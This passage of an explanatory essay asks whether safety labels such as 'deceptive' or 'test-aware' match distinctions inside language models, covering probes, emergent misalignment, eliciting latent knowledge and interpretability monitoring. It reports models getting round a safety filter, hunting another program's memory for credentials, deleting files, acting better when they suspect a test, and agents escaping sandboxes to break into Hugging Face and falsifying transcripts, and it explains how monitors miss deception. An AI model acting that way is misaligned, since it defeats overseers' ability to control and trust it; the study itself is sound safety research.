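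It is harder to say what the third group represents. Every "neither" statement contains made-up words, so the probe may have found unfamiliar names. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that their invented statements need further validation as stand-ins for real gaps in knowledge. They also did not show that the model uses the "neither" signal, because their interventions tested the "true" direction. They shifted the activations along that direction just before the end of a sentence and compared the effect on the right ending with the effect on a random one. The shift favoured the right ending, with a standardised effect of 0.44 for their direction and 0.41 for the one found by Bürger and colleagues' method.

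A follow-up, *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025), adds familiar fiction to the invented places. It also labels fictional statements as "neither", such as one that puts Bikini Bottom, the cartoon home of SpongeBob SquarePants, in the Pacific Ocean. The researchers relabelled some of these statements as true, retrained the probe, and counted how many real truths it no longer classified as true. Across 21 models, the median loss was always below 8%.

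The researchers then put 100 of the statements into a prompt and asked the models about real facts. When the statements were about invented cities, the typical model no longer agreed with about half of the true statements about cities that it had accepted before. Statements about well-known fictional cities had this effect about half as often.

The two tests change different things, so they don't show that a model's beliefs are stable inside and only its answers waver. Retraining a probe changes the labels but not the activations, and a probe with thousands of dimensions can often fit the new labels while still fitting the old ones. The prompt changes the activations themselves. So far, there is good evidence that models with 3 to 14 billion parameters separate "neither" from both "true" and "false" for simple sentences. It is not yet known whether they separate fiction, ignorance and nonsense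 the way people do.

### What a deception probe detects

A false statement can be a mistake, so whether it is deceptive also depends on what the speaker believes and wants. Some probes for deception still score very high. *Rift* (2026) describes a linear probe, trained only on lies in English, that separated lies from honest answers in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German with an AUC of 1.000. AUC is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen lie higher than a randomly chosen honest answer, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

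The probe also transferred to other model families. Different models use different internal coordinates, so the researchers described each example by its similarity to 48 reference examples that all the models had processed. The probe transferred less completely between model families than between languages, and the researchers call the shared signature only partly independent of the model and of how the lie is elicited.

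These results make it unlikely that the probe detects particular English words, but they don't show that it detects an intention to deceive. The lies and the honest answers came from different prompts, and the prompts for lies were longer. *Rift* pads the honest prompts with neutral filler, from about 43 tokens to 73, to address the difference in length. The prompts still differ in what they ask for, so the probe could be responding to the request for a false answer, which would still be present after translation.

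Tests on a wider range of cases are less favorable. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compares 2,000 deception probes and attributes 70.6% of the variation in their performance to the wording of the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. The layer and the training data mattered far less. Choosing the best probe for each kind of deception raised AUC by 0.108 over the baseline, compared with 0.032 for a single probe used on every kind. The larger figure is inflated because the researchers chose those probes after seeing the results, but experiments on artificial data suggest that matching probes to types of deception also works when the type is known in advance. Different probes seemed to pick up different properties of the text. These results suggest either that models split "deceptive" into several things or that the label covers several things with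 no common part.

### Why examples of deception are hard to label

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers don't yet have the examples they would need to find out whether safety labels match the distinctions models make. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system tries to give someone a false belief in order to bring about some outcome. A stick insect doesn't meet this definition, because it misleads predators without trying to. A dog that whines at the door in order to play outside may not meet it either, since it may have learned only that whining gets the door opened. A poker player who bluffs does meet it, because the player is relying on what the opponent will believe and would act differently against an opponent who could see the cards.

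A language model trained to give wrong answers whenever the user is called Alice has probably learned a reflex triggered by the name. To show that it deceives Alice based on what she knows, researchers would have to vary what she knows and check whether the model's behaviour changes to suit. Without such tests, a dataset of "deceptive" answers may contain mostly reflexes, and a probe that finds them may miss deception that depends on what the user knows.

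Role-play also makes dishonesty hard to label. One honesty benchmark tells the model that it is a secret service agent who has hidden a security breach, and then has the President ask about it. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach, but it also described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as a novelist might. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini what job the author of such prompts probably had, it often guessed AI safety researcher. The benchmark would count the denial as dishonest, but Gemini may have been playing a part, like an actor who says false things on stage without deceiving the audience.

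A prompt can also change what the model believes. When the researchers' system prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, Gemini kept claiming to be Qwen even after they told it to stop role-playing, although the same request almost always made it drop the benchmark's characters. Telling Gemini to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have this lasting effect, so simple obedience is a poor explanation. If Gemini had come to believe that it was Qwen, then "I am Qwen" was an honest mistake, and a researcher who labelled it a lie would be training a probe on mislabelled examples.

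These cases all arise because it is hard to infer what a language model believes and wants from what it does. People usually infer a belief from an action and a desire. For example, a dog that wants food and runs to the kitchen probably believes there is food there. An animal's desires are easy to guess, but researchers are unsure about both the beliefs and the desires of a language model, so one action fits many combinations of the two. Conversation makes this worse because the model's words are usually its only actions.

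Smith and colleagues consider several possible solutions. Researchers could detect statements the model believes to be false, whatever its motive, but they would still need to know what it believes. They could use examples in which the model writes out a plan to deceive, but a probe trained on those might detect only written plans. The most hopeful suggestion is to study models that take actions, such as coding agents, because their actions can contradict what they say.

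Even perfect labels might not match a distinction inside the model. A chess program that searches through possible moves will sometimes play a discovered attack, in which one piece moves aside and exposes an enemy piece to another. An opponent can recognise this habit even if nothing in the program represents discovered attacks, because each one comes from the same general search. Strategic deception in a language model could similarly be a real pattern of behaviour that no single part of the model produces. Smith and colleagues don't think this exact mechanism is very plausible for language models, but the chess example shows that a useful category of behaviour can lack an internal counterpart.

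It is too early to say whether models have a distinction that matches "strategically deceptive", because the high scores come mostly from lies that someone asked the model to tell.

### Insecure code and the character behind it

In the last case, the label describes a training set. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, usually on a narrow task. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for computer code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. A person would describe the lesson as "write insecure code". The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect called emergent misalignment.

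*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a control experiment in which the original researchers presented the same flawed code as material for a security course. Most of the broad misalignment disappeared, which shows that the code alone did not cause it. When the code came with no such context, the model had apparently learned something about the sort of assistant that would hand over such code without a good reason.

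*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a gap between the concepts people use for the training task, such as "insecure code", and those they would use for its effect, such as "generally evil". The OpenAI team wrote bad advice in eight other areas, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics, and fine-tuned GPT-4o separately on each. Every set of bad advice made the model broadly misaligned, while good advice on the same subjects did not. A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than absurdly wrong advice.

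Reinforcement learning had a similar effect. The models wrote their own answers and received only a score, which was higher for wrong answers. A score carries far less information than thousands of written examples, so Wang and colleagues suspect that training draws on something the model already represents. Some models trained this way mentioned a "bad boy" persona in their written reasoning.

To find what had changed inside, they used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents:

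1. They compared each latent's average activity before and after fine-tuning, on 44 questions that might bring out misaligned answers.
2. They kept the 1,000 latents with interesting increases and added each one's direction to the original model's activations.
3. They selected the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly, and used texts that activate them to work out what each stood for.

"Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment" studies versions of GPT-4o that became misaligned after fine-tuning on bad advice. The latent with the strongest effect on misalignment was labeled "toxic persona". Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it made the fine-tuned models behave better. It was active in all the misaligned models examined, whichever subject the bad advice covered.

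Because the team chose these latents for their effect on behaviour, the steering results can't also confirm the name "toxic persona". The name is a human description of the texts that activate a latent, and it has the usual problems of such descriptions. The important finding here, that one direction works across so many fine-tuned models, doesn't depend on the name. People would put insecure code, bad medical advice and bad car advice in different categories, but the model learns largely the same thing from them.

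Later studies also support this. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that four unrelated subjects share a small set of directions that were present before any fine-tuning. When the researchers removed these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning, the rate of broad misalignment fell from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to a model that had never been fine-tuned raised the rate to as much as 45.4%. Spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more subjects made the misalignment worse. If the model had learned a separate narrow behavior from each subject, having less data per subject should have weakened each behavior.

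Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of the character in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. In four open models, fine-tuning on bad data strengthened latents related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened ones related to safety and to being an assistant. Steering single latents produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. They then searched a million web documents for text connected with these latents and found recurring stories about villains and domination. This is consistent with the idea that models learn the character from fiction. But the latents are varied enough that "a character" may be shorthand for several traits that usually occur together.

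*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) cites two studies by Soligo and colleagues that bear on why a model would learn the broad lesson when the narrow one fits the training data just as well. One found that models trained on different narrow datasets end up with nearly the same direction, and the other argues that the broad solution is easier to find in training.

This label has the strongest causal evidence of the four, since separate groups have produced and suppressed the behaviour in several models. It is less clear that the narrow category disappears. Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuning on about 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. However, *Knowingly Wrong* reports that Dubiński and colleagues showed that later training on harmless data can hide misalignment from general tests while leaving it intact on prompts that resemble the original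 training data. A model could therefore learn the broad character and also retain information about when to express it.

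## What a mismatch means for oversight

A mismatch between people's categories and a model's can be harmless. For example, people might use one word for two kinds of deception that a model represents separately. This doesn't matter if a monitor catches both kinds, but it is a problem if the monitor is good at catching one and bad at catching the other.

### One label for two kinds of deception

Suppose a model represents false statements and misleading omissions separately, and developers train a probe mostly on false statements. In this invented example, the probe catches 95% of deceptive false statements and 10% of deceptive omissions. The table shows how many of 100 deceptive answers it would catch.

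| Mix of deceptive answers | False statements caught | Omissions caught | Total caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 false statements, 20 omissions | 76 | 2 | 78 |
| 20 false statements, 80 omissions | 19 | 8 | 27 |

If $p$ is the share of false statements, the probe catches

$$0.95p + 0.10(1-p) = 0.10 + 0.85p.$$

A test set labelled only "deceptive" and "honest" gives a single rate for whatever mix of answers it happens to contain. Collecting more answers in the same mix doesn't help. With 1,000 deceptive answers in the 80:20 mix, the usual 95% interval runs from about 75% to 81%, which doesn't show developers that the rate could be 27% with a different mix. To find that out, they would have to sort the answers by kind, and the labels give them no reason to do so.

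Acting on the probe's alarms can also change the mix of false statements and omissions. If the developers retrain the model until it stops giving the 78 answers that the probe caught, 4 false statements and 18 omissions remain. On new cases in those proportions, the probe would catch about 25%. This can happen even if the model hasn't learned to evade the probe.

### Getting a model to report what it knows

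One response is to ask the model directly. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, explain why this is hard using the example of an AI system that guards a diamond. The system predicts what a security camera would show after each of many possible sequences of actions, then carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people. A video can look good because the diamond is safe or because somebody has tampered with the camera. To predict the video correctly in the second case, the system must also predict the tampering.

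The developers therefore train a "reporter", an extra part that reads the system's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They can supply correct answers only for scenes that people understand. Two very different reporters would do equally well on those scenes: a direct translator, which converts what the system has worked out into human terms, and a human simulator, which predicts what a person would believe after watching the video.

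| Scene | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | "It's there" | "It's there" |
| A thief takes it in full view | "It's gone" | "It's gone" |
| A thief takes it behind a perfect fake image | "It's gone" | "It's there" |

Only the first two rows can appear in the training data with reliable labels, so both reporters get the same training loss. If the labellers make mistakes, training favours the simulator, because it copies those mistakes.

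If the system had a single variable for "diamond on the pedestal", a translator could just look it up. But the system might record what occupies each point in space, and the translator would then have to search those points for a diamond. If the system represented only atoms, the translation would be longer still. The simulator needs a model of human reasoning, which stays the same size however much the system's concepts differ from ours. So a penalty on complicated reporters, which should favour the translator when the two ontologies are close, could favour the simulator when they are far apart.

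Christiano and colleagues consider several other penalties. Penalising computation time is more promising because a translator can reuse work the system has already done, and they leave open whether this would succeed. Another option is to penalise a reporter for waiting for the predicted video, which the system computes last. Their counterexample is a thief who tampers with the camera first and steals the diamond only if nobody will notice. What a person will believe is then settled before what happens to the diamond, so a reporter penalised for waiting could answer with the belief.

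Other people's proposals had similar problems. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes the idea of rewarding reporters whose answers vary more. A simulator could satisfy that by using the system's internal state as a random seed to choose among the stories that fit the video. *ELK contest submission route understanding through the human*, a contest entry, proposes making the system predict through human concepts, so that a reporter that discarded information would make the predictions worse. This rules out the mismatch, but a system that predicts well because its concepts are better than human ones would presumably become less accurate.

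These worst-case arguments show that training could produce a simulator, but not that it usually does. Christiano and colleagues also assume that the system reasons with a tidy network of variables and probabilities, though they expect real systems to be messier and no easier to translate. They doubt that an AI will think purely in atoms, and worry mainly about a mismatch too messy for people to describe as higher or lower level. They could not say whether this part of the problem was 50% of the remaining difficulty or 5%.

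In Othello-GPT, translating ownership into colour takes one multiplication. If most mismatches are this simple to translate, honest reporters may be fairly easy to find.

### Will models come to share people's concepts?

The natural abstraction hypothesis, proposed by AI safety researcher John Wentworth, is an argument that a model's concepts should match human ones. According to the hypothesis, most details of any part of the world don't affect things far away from it, and what does affect them fits into a short summary. For example, a tank of gas contains an enormous number of molecules, but temperature and pressure are enough to predict most of its effect on its surroundings. If any efficient learner would find the same summaries, a capable model should have something close to the human concept of a diamond.

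In 2024, Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola proposed a related idea, the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that neural networks trained on different data represent the world in more similar ways as they become more capable. They gave pictures to vision models and their captions to language models, then checked whether items that were neighbours in one model were neighbours in the other. Better language models matched the vision models more closely. But the best scores were only about 0.16 out of 1, and the researchers left open whether that was strong agreement plus noise or poor agreement.

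Later tests of convergence gave mixed results. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), Jha and colleagues translated between the internal codes of different text models without any matched examples, which would be very hard if the codes had unrelated shapes. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that standard similarity scores rise with network size even when there is no real agreement. Correcting for this removed much of the apparent convergence in overall geometry, but the agreement about which items are neighbours remained.

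If the same things are similar in the researchers' decomposition and the model's, translating between the two is easier, but their category boundaries can still differ. Two librarians can agree about which books are alike and still divide the shelves differently.

Models could also converge on concepts that people don't use. Networks trained on modular addition repeatedly learn to represent numbers as points on a circle, and hardly anybody adds that way. AlphaZero had chess concepts that grandmasters needed lessons to use. The natural abstraction argument seems much stronger for diamonds than for "deceptive" or "harmful", since people draw those boundaries partly for legal and moral reasons that may do little to help a model predict text. Developers who need a monitor now can't assume the mismatch will go away.

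### What developers have read from model internals

The fullest published example is Anthropic's April 2026 system card, or safety report, for Claude Mythos Preview. To monitor the model during training, Anthropic staff began with a list of concepts, including deception, unsafe behaviour, distress and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended). An automated procedure wrote pairs of texts with and without each concept and used them to choose latents from a sparse autoencoder. The staff later added some latents that had stood out in individual investigations.

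They flagged a transcript if one of these latents reached the top 1% of its usual range. Claude then sorted the flagged transcripts into groups, and the staff discarded groups where a latent had fired for a harmless reason, such as the model reading about manipulation or writing a villain's lines. People reviewed the most worrying of the remaining groups. The search therefore began with human categories, and the extra latents were the main chance of catching something nobody had listed. The discarded groups show the reverse problem, where one latent covers things that a safety team needs to distinguish.

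Sometimes the latent readings added a lot of useful information. In one episode, the model was told not to read records that contained the answer to its task, but an overly broad search returned the answer anyway. No worrying latents were active when the model wrote the search, which suggests that it found the answer by accident. Latents for cheating became active once the answer appeared, and latents for avoiding suspicion became active as the model widened its margin of error to look less certain than it was. The model's written reasoning supported the same interpretation, so the conclusion did not depend on the latent labels alone.

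Overseers who read only the labels on a model's latents can misjudge what the model believes. In one case, a safety filter blocked a script because it contained a dangerous permissions setting. The model agreed with the block, then left the setting out and arranged for the user to add it when starting the script. Latents labelled as policy violation and secrecy fired, although the text mentioned neither. The *Claude Mythos Preview system card* groups this episode with others in its summary and concludes that the model versions involved "were aware their actions were deceptive", but its detailed analysis is more careful. A verbalizer, which describes activations in words, presented the workaround as legitimate, and Anthropic concluded that the latents tracked the act of getting round a check, not a belief that doing so was wrong.

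A label can also mislead about what a latent does. One user asked the model to sign and upload a code change without giving it the necessary credentials. The model searched another program's memory for them, and a latent labelled "unsafe and risky code" was active. The model searched less both when the researchers strengthened that latent, often because it refused to go on, and when they weakened it, because it stuck to ordinary methods. They think the latent represents both the risky act and disapproval of it. In some other settings, a moderate boost made the bad behaviour more common and a larger one made it rarer. High activity could therefore come before either a violation or a refusal, so a monitor should not treat it as proof of bad intent.

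Emotional labels were even worse guides to the model's behavior. Adding directions for "peaceful" or "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and take more destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission. Adding directions for frustration or paranoia had the opposite effect. The same pattern appeared without steering in the activations just before destructive actions, so a monitor that treated calm as a sign of safety would have rated the riskier moments as safer.

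Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 again reports that when the model acts recklessly, it is aware that its actions are transgressive. The permissions case raises the question of which sense of "aware" the readings support: that the model represents a rule, that it represents breaking the rule, or that it represents the breach as wrong.

Developers don't always have such readings when they most need them. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their sandboxes and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) points out that neither OpenAI's report nor the one from outside investigators mentions activations or interpretability. The investigators couldn't run the main model. They relied on about 1,300 transcripts, and found that the agents had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7% of the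 transcripts evaluated. Henry also quotes Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which wrote in December 2025 that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours". The incident is therefore a good reason to develop internal readings, but weak evidence that today's would have helped.

### Does the model think it is being tested?

Government testers mostly watch what models do and write. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before their release, reported in December that several of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving system are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). Some are weakening faster than the institute had expected, according to the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026).

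In its tests for sabotage, UK AISI compared Mythos Preview's written reasoning with what the model told users. When the model was continuing sabotage that its earlier reasoning had discussed, the two disagreed in 65% of cases, compared with 5–8% for two older Claude models. The institute doesn't know why. It also names test awareness as an important limit on its results, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently.

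There is direct evidence that some models behave better when they think they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment with a tempting way to cheat. Adding one line that said the environment was part of a benchmark cut its cheating from 34% to 7%. For Fable 5.1, the same line made almost no difference (57% and 53%). peralice calls the work, which took only a couple of days, very tentative. An earlier study of two OpenAI models, summarised in *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights September 25*, edited the models' written reasoning instead. Removing the thought that this might be a test raised covert rule-breaking from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting it lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%.

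Internal readings could help detect when a model suspects a test without writing so. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran its verbalizer at the start of each of the model's turns and searched the descriptions for signs that the model suspected an evaluation. Excluding audits that told the model it was in a test, 7.6% of turns showed awareness, mostly unspoken, and another 9.4% were ambiguous. In about 2,700 turns from real coding sessions inside the company, Anthropic found unspoken awareness in only seven. These sessions are a useful control, though Anthropic warns that false positives could be more common in real conversations with higher stakes.

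Anthropic also built a probe for the same concept, using prompts that announced a test and matching prompts that didn't. The probe was noisy and agreed only weakly with the verbalizer. One possible reason is that the model represents being told about a test differently from working it out from clues. Another is that the verbalizer's "test" is too broad. In one conversation about consciousness, its descriptions included "sophisticated manipulation test", which could mean a developer's evaluation or a user trying to trick the model.

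The tools also disagreed when the model deleted a test file it had been told not to modify. The verbalizer mentioned a grader on about 10% of tokens, but no latent for graders was active. Anthropic trusted the verbalizer and suspected that its sparse autoencoder was too small to have learned such a latent. That seems plausible, but the verbalizer can also invent details, and nobody tested whether the supposed thoughts about a grader affected what the model did.

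Anthropic did intervene on test awareness more generally, by suppressing directions for it and for sensitivity to monitoring. In audits of an early version, this moderately increased misbehaviour, mainly helping users with harmful requests, but had little effect on power-seeking or self-preservation. Suppressing directions built from unrelated sentences, such as ones about trains, had smaller effects or none, so the increase didn't come merely from disturbing the model. But a direction for "I am being tested" might also represent some general caution, which this comparison wouldn't reveal.

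The measure has since changed. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the card for Claude Mythos 5.2 counts a transcript only if the model internally treats the situation as a test and this affects a real choice. By that standard, 43% of audit transcripts qualified, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. These figures can't be compared with the 7.6%, which counted turns and required no effect on behaviour. cheema objects that the card gives almost no estimate of how the awareness changed behaviour, or in which direction. The new definition also combines a belief and its effect in one label, and a judge model decides whether both are present. If the score rises, readers can't tell whether the model suspects tests more often or acts on its suspicions more often.

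In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) separate two other meanings of "test awareness" by studying both a model's ability to distinguish tests from real use and its propensity to do so. A model could be good at this when asked, yet rarely consider the question on its own.

### When good prediction is enough

A monitor doesn't need to match the model's own distinctions as long as its alarms are right. For example, Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect an internal signal accompanying reward hacking and are efficient enough to run in real time. Even if the signal isn't the model's concept of cheating, developers can use it to find transcripts worth reading, provided it reliably appears when models cheat.

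This is a good argument for using a monitor in conditions like those in which developers tested it. Burning alcohol gives off very little smoke, so a smoke alarm with an excellent record in kitchens might fail in a distillery, and its record would not reveal the risk. Someone who knew what the alarm responded to could anticipate the problem.

Anthropic found that the effects of individual latents on Mythos Preview's behaviour often shifted during post-training, so a label checked on one version may not hold for the next. Test awareness can also make probes unreliable. Developers get many of their examples of bad behaviour from staged scenarios, in which the model may suspect a test. A probe trained on these examples could learn a mixture of "deceptive" and "suspects a test", then miss deception in real use, when the model doesn't suspect a test.

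The most useful check on such a monitor is to leave a whole kind of deception out of the training examples and measure how much of that kind the monitor catches. In the invented example, leaving out omissions would reveal the 10% at once. Developers should then report the rate for each kind, since the overall rate depends on the mix of kinds, which nobody knows in advance. They should also compare the monitor with one that reads only the text, as Garg's work on probes suggests, and repeat all the tests whenever the model changes. When two tools for the same concept disagree, as Anthropic's probe and verbalizer did, the transcripts where they differ are a good place to look for a distinction the label misses.

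What developers do with the alarms also matters. Anthropic sometimes fixed training problems that its latents had revealed, but it never directly rewarded or penalised the model for their activity. Direct penalties would favour misbehaviour that doesn't activate the latents. Even the indirect fixes remove the kinds of misbehaviour that the monitor detects, so its catch rate on old examples will gradually become a worse guide to how well it detects what remains. Measuring how much it now misses requires new examples found without the monitor.
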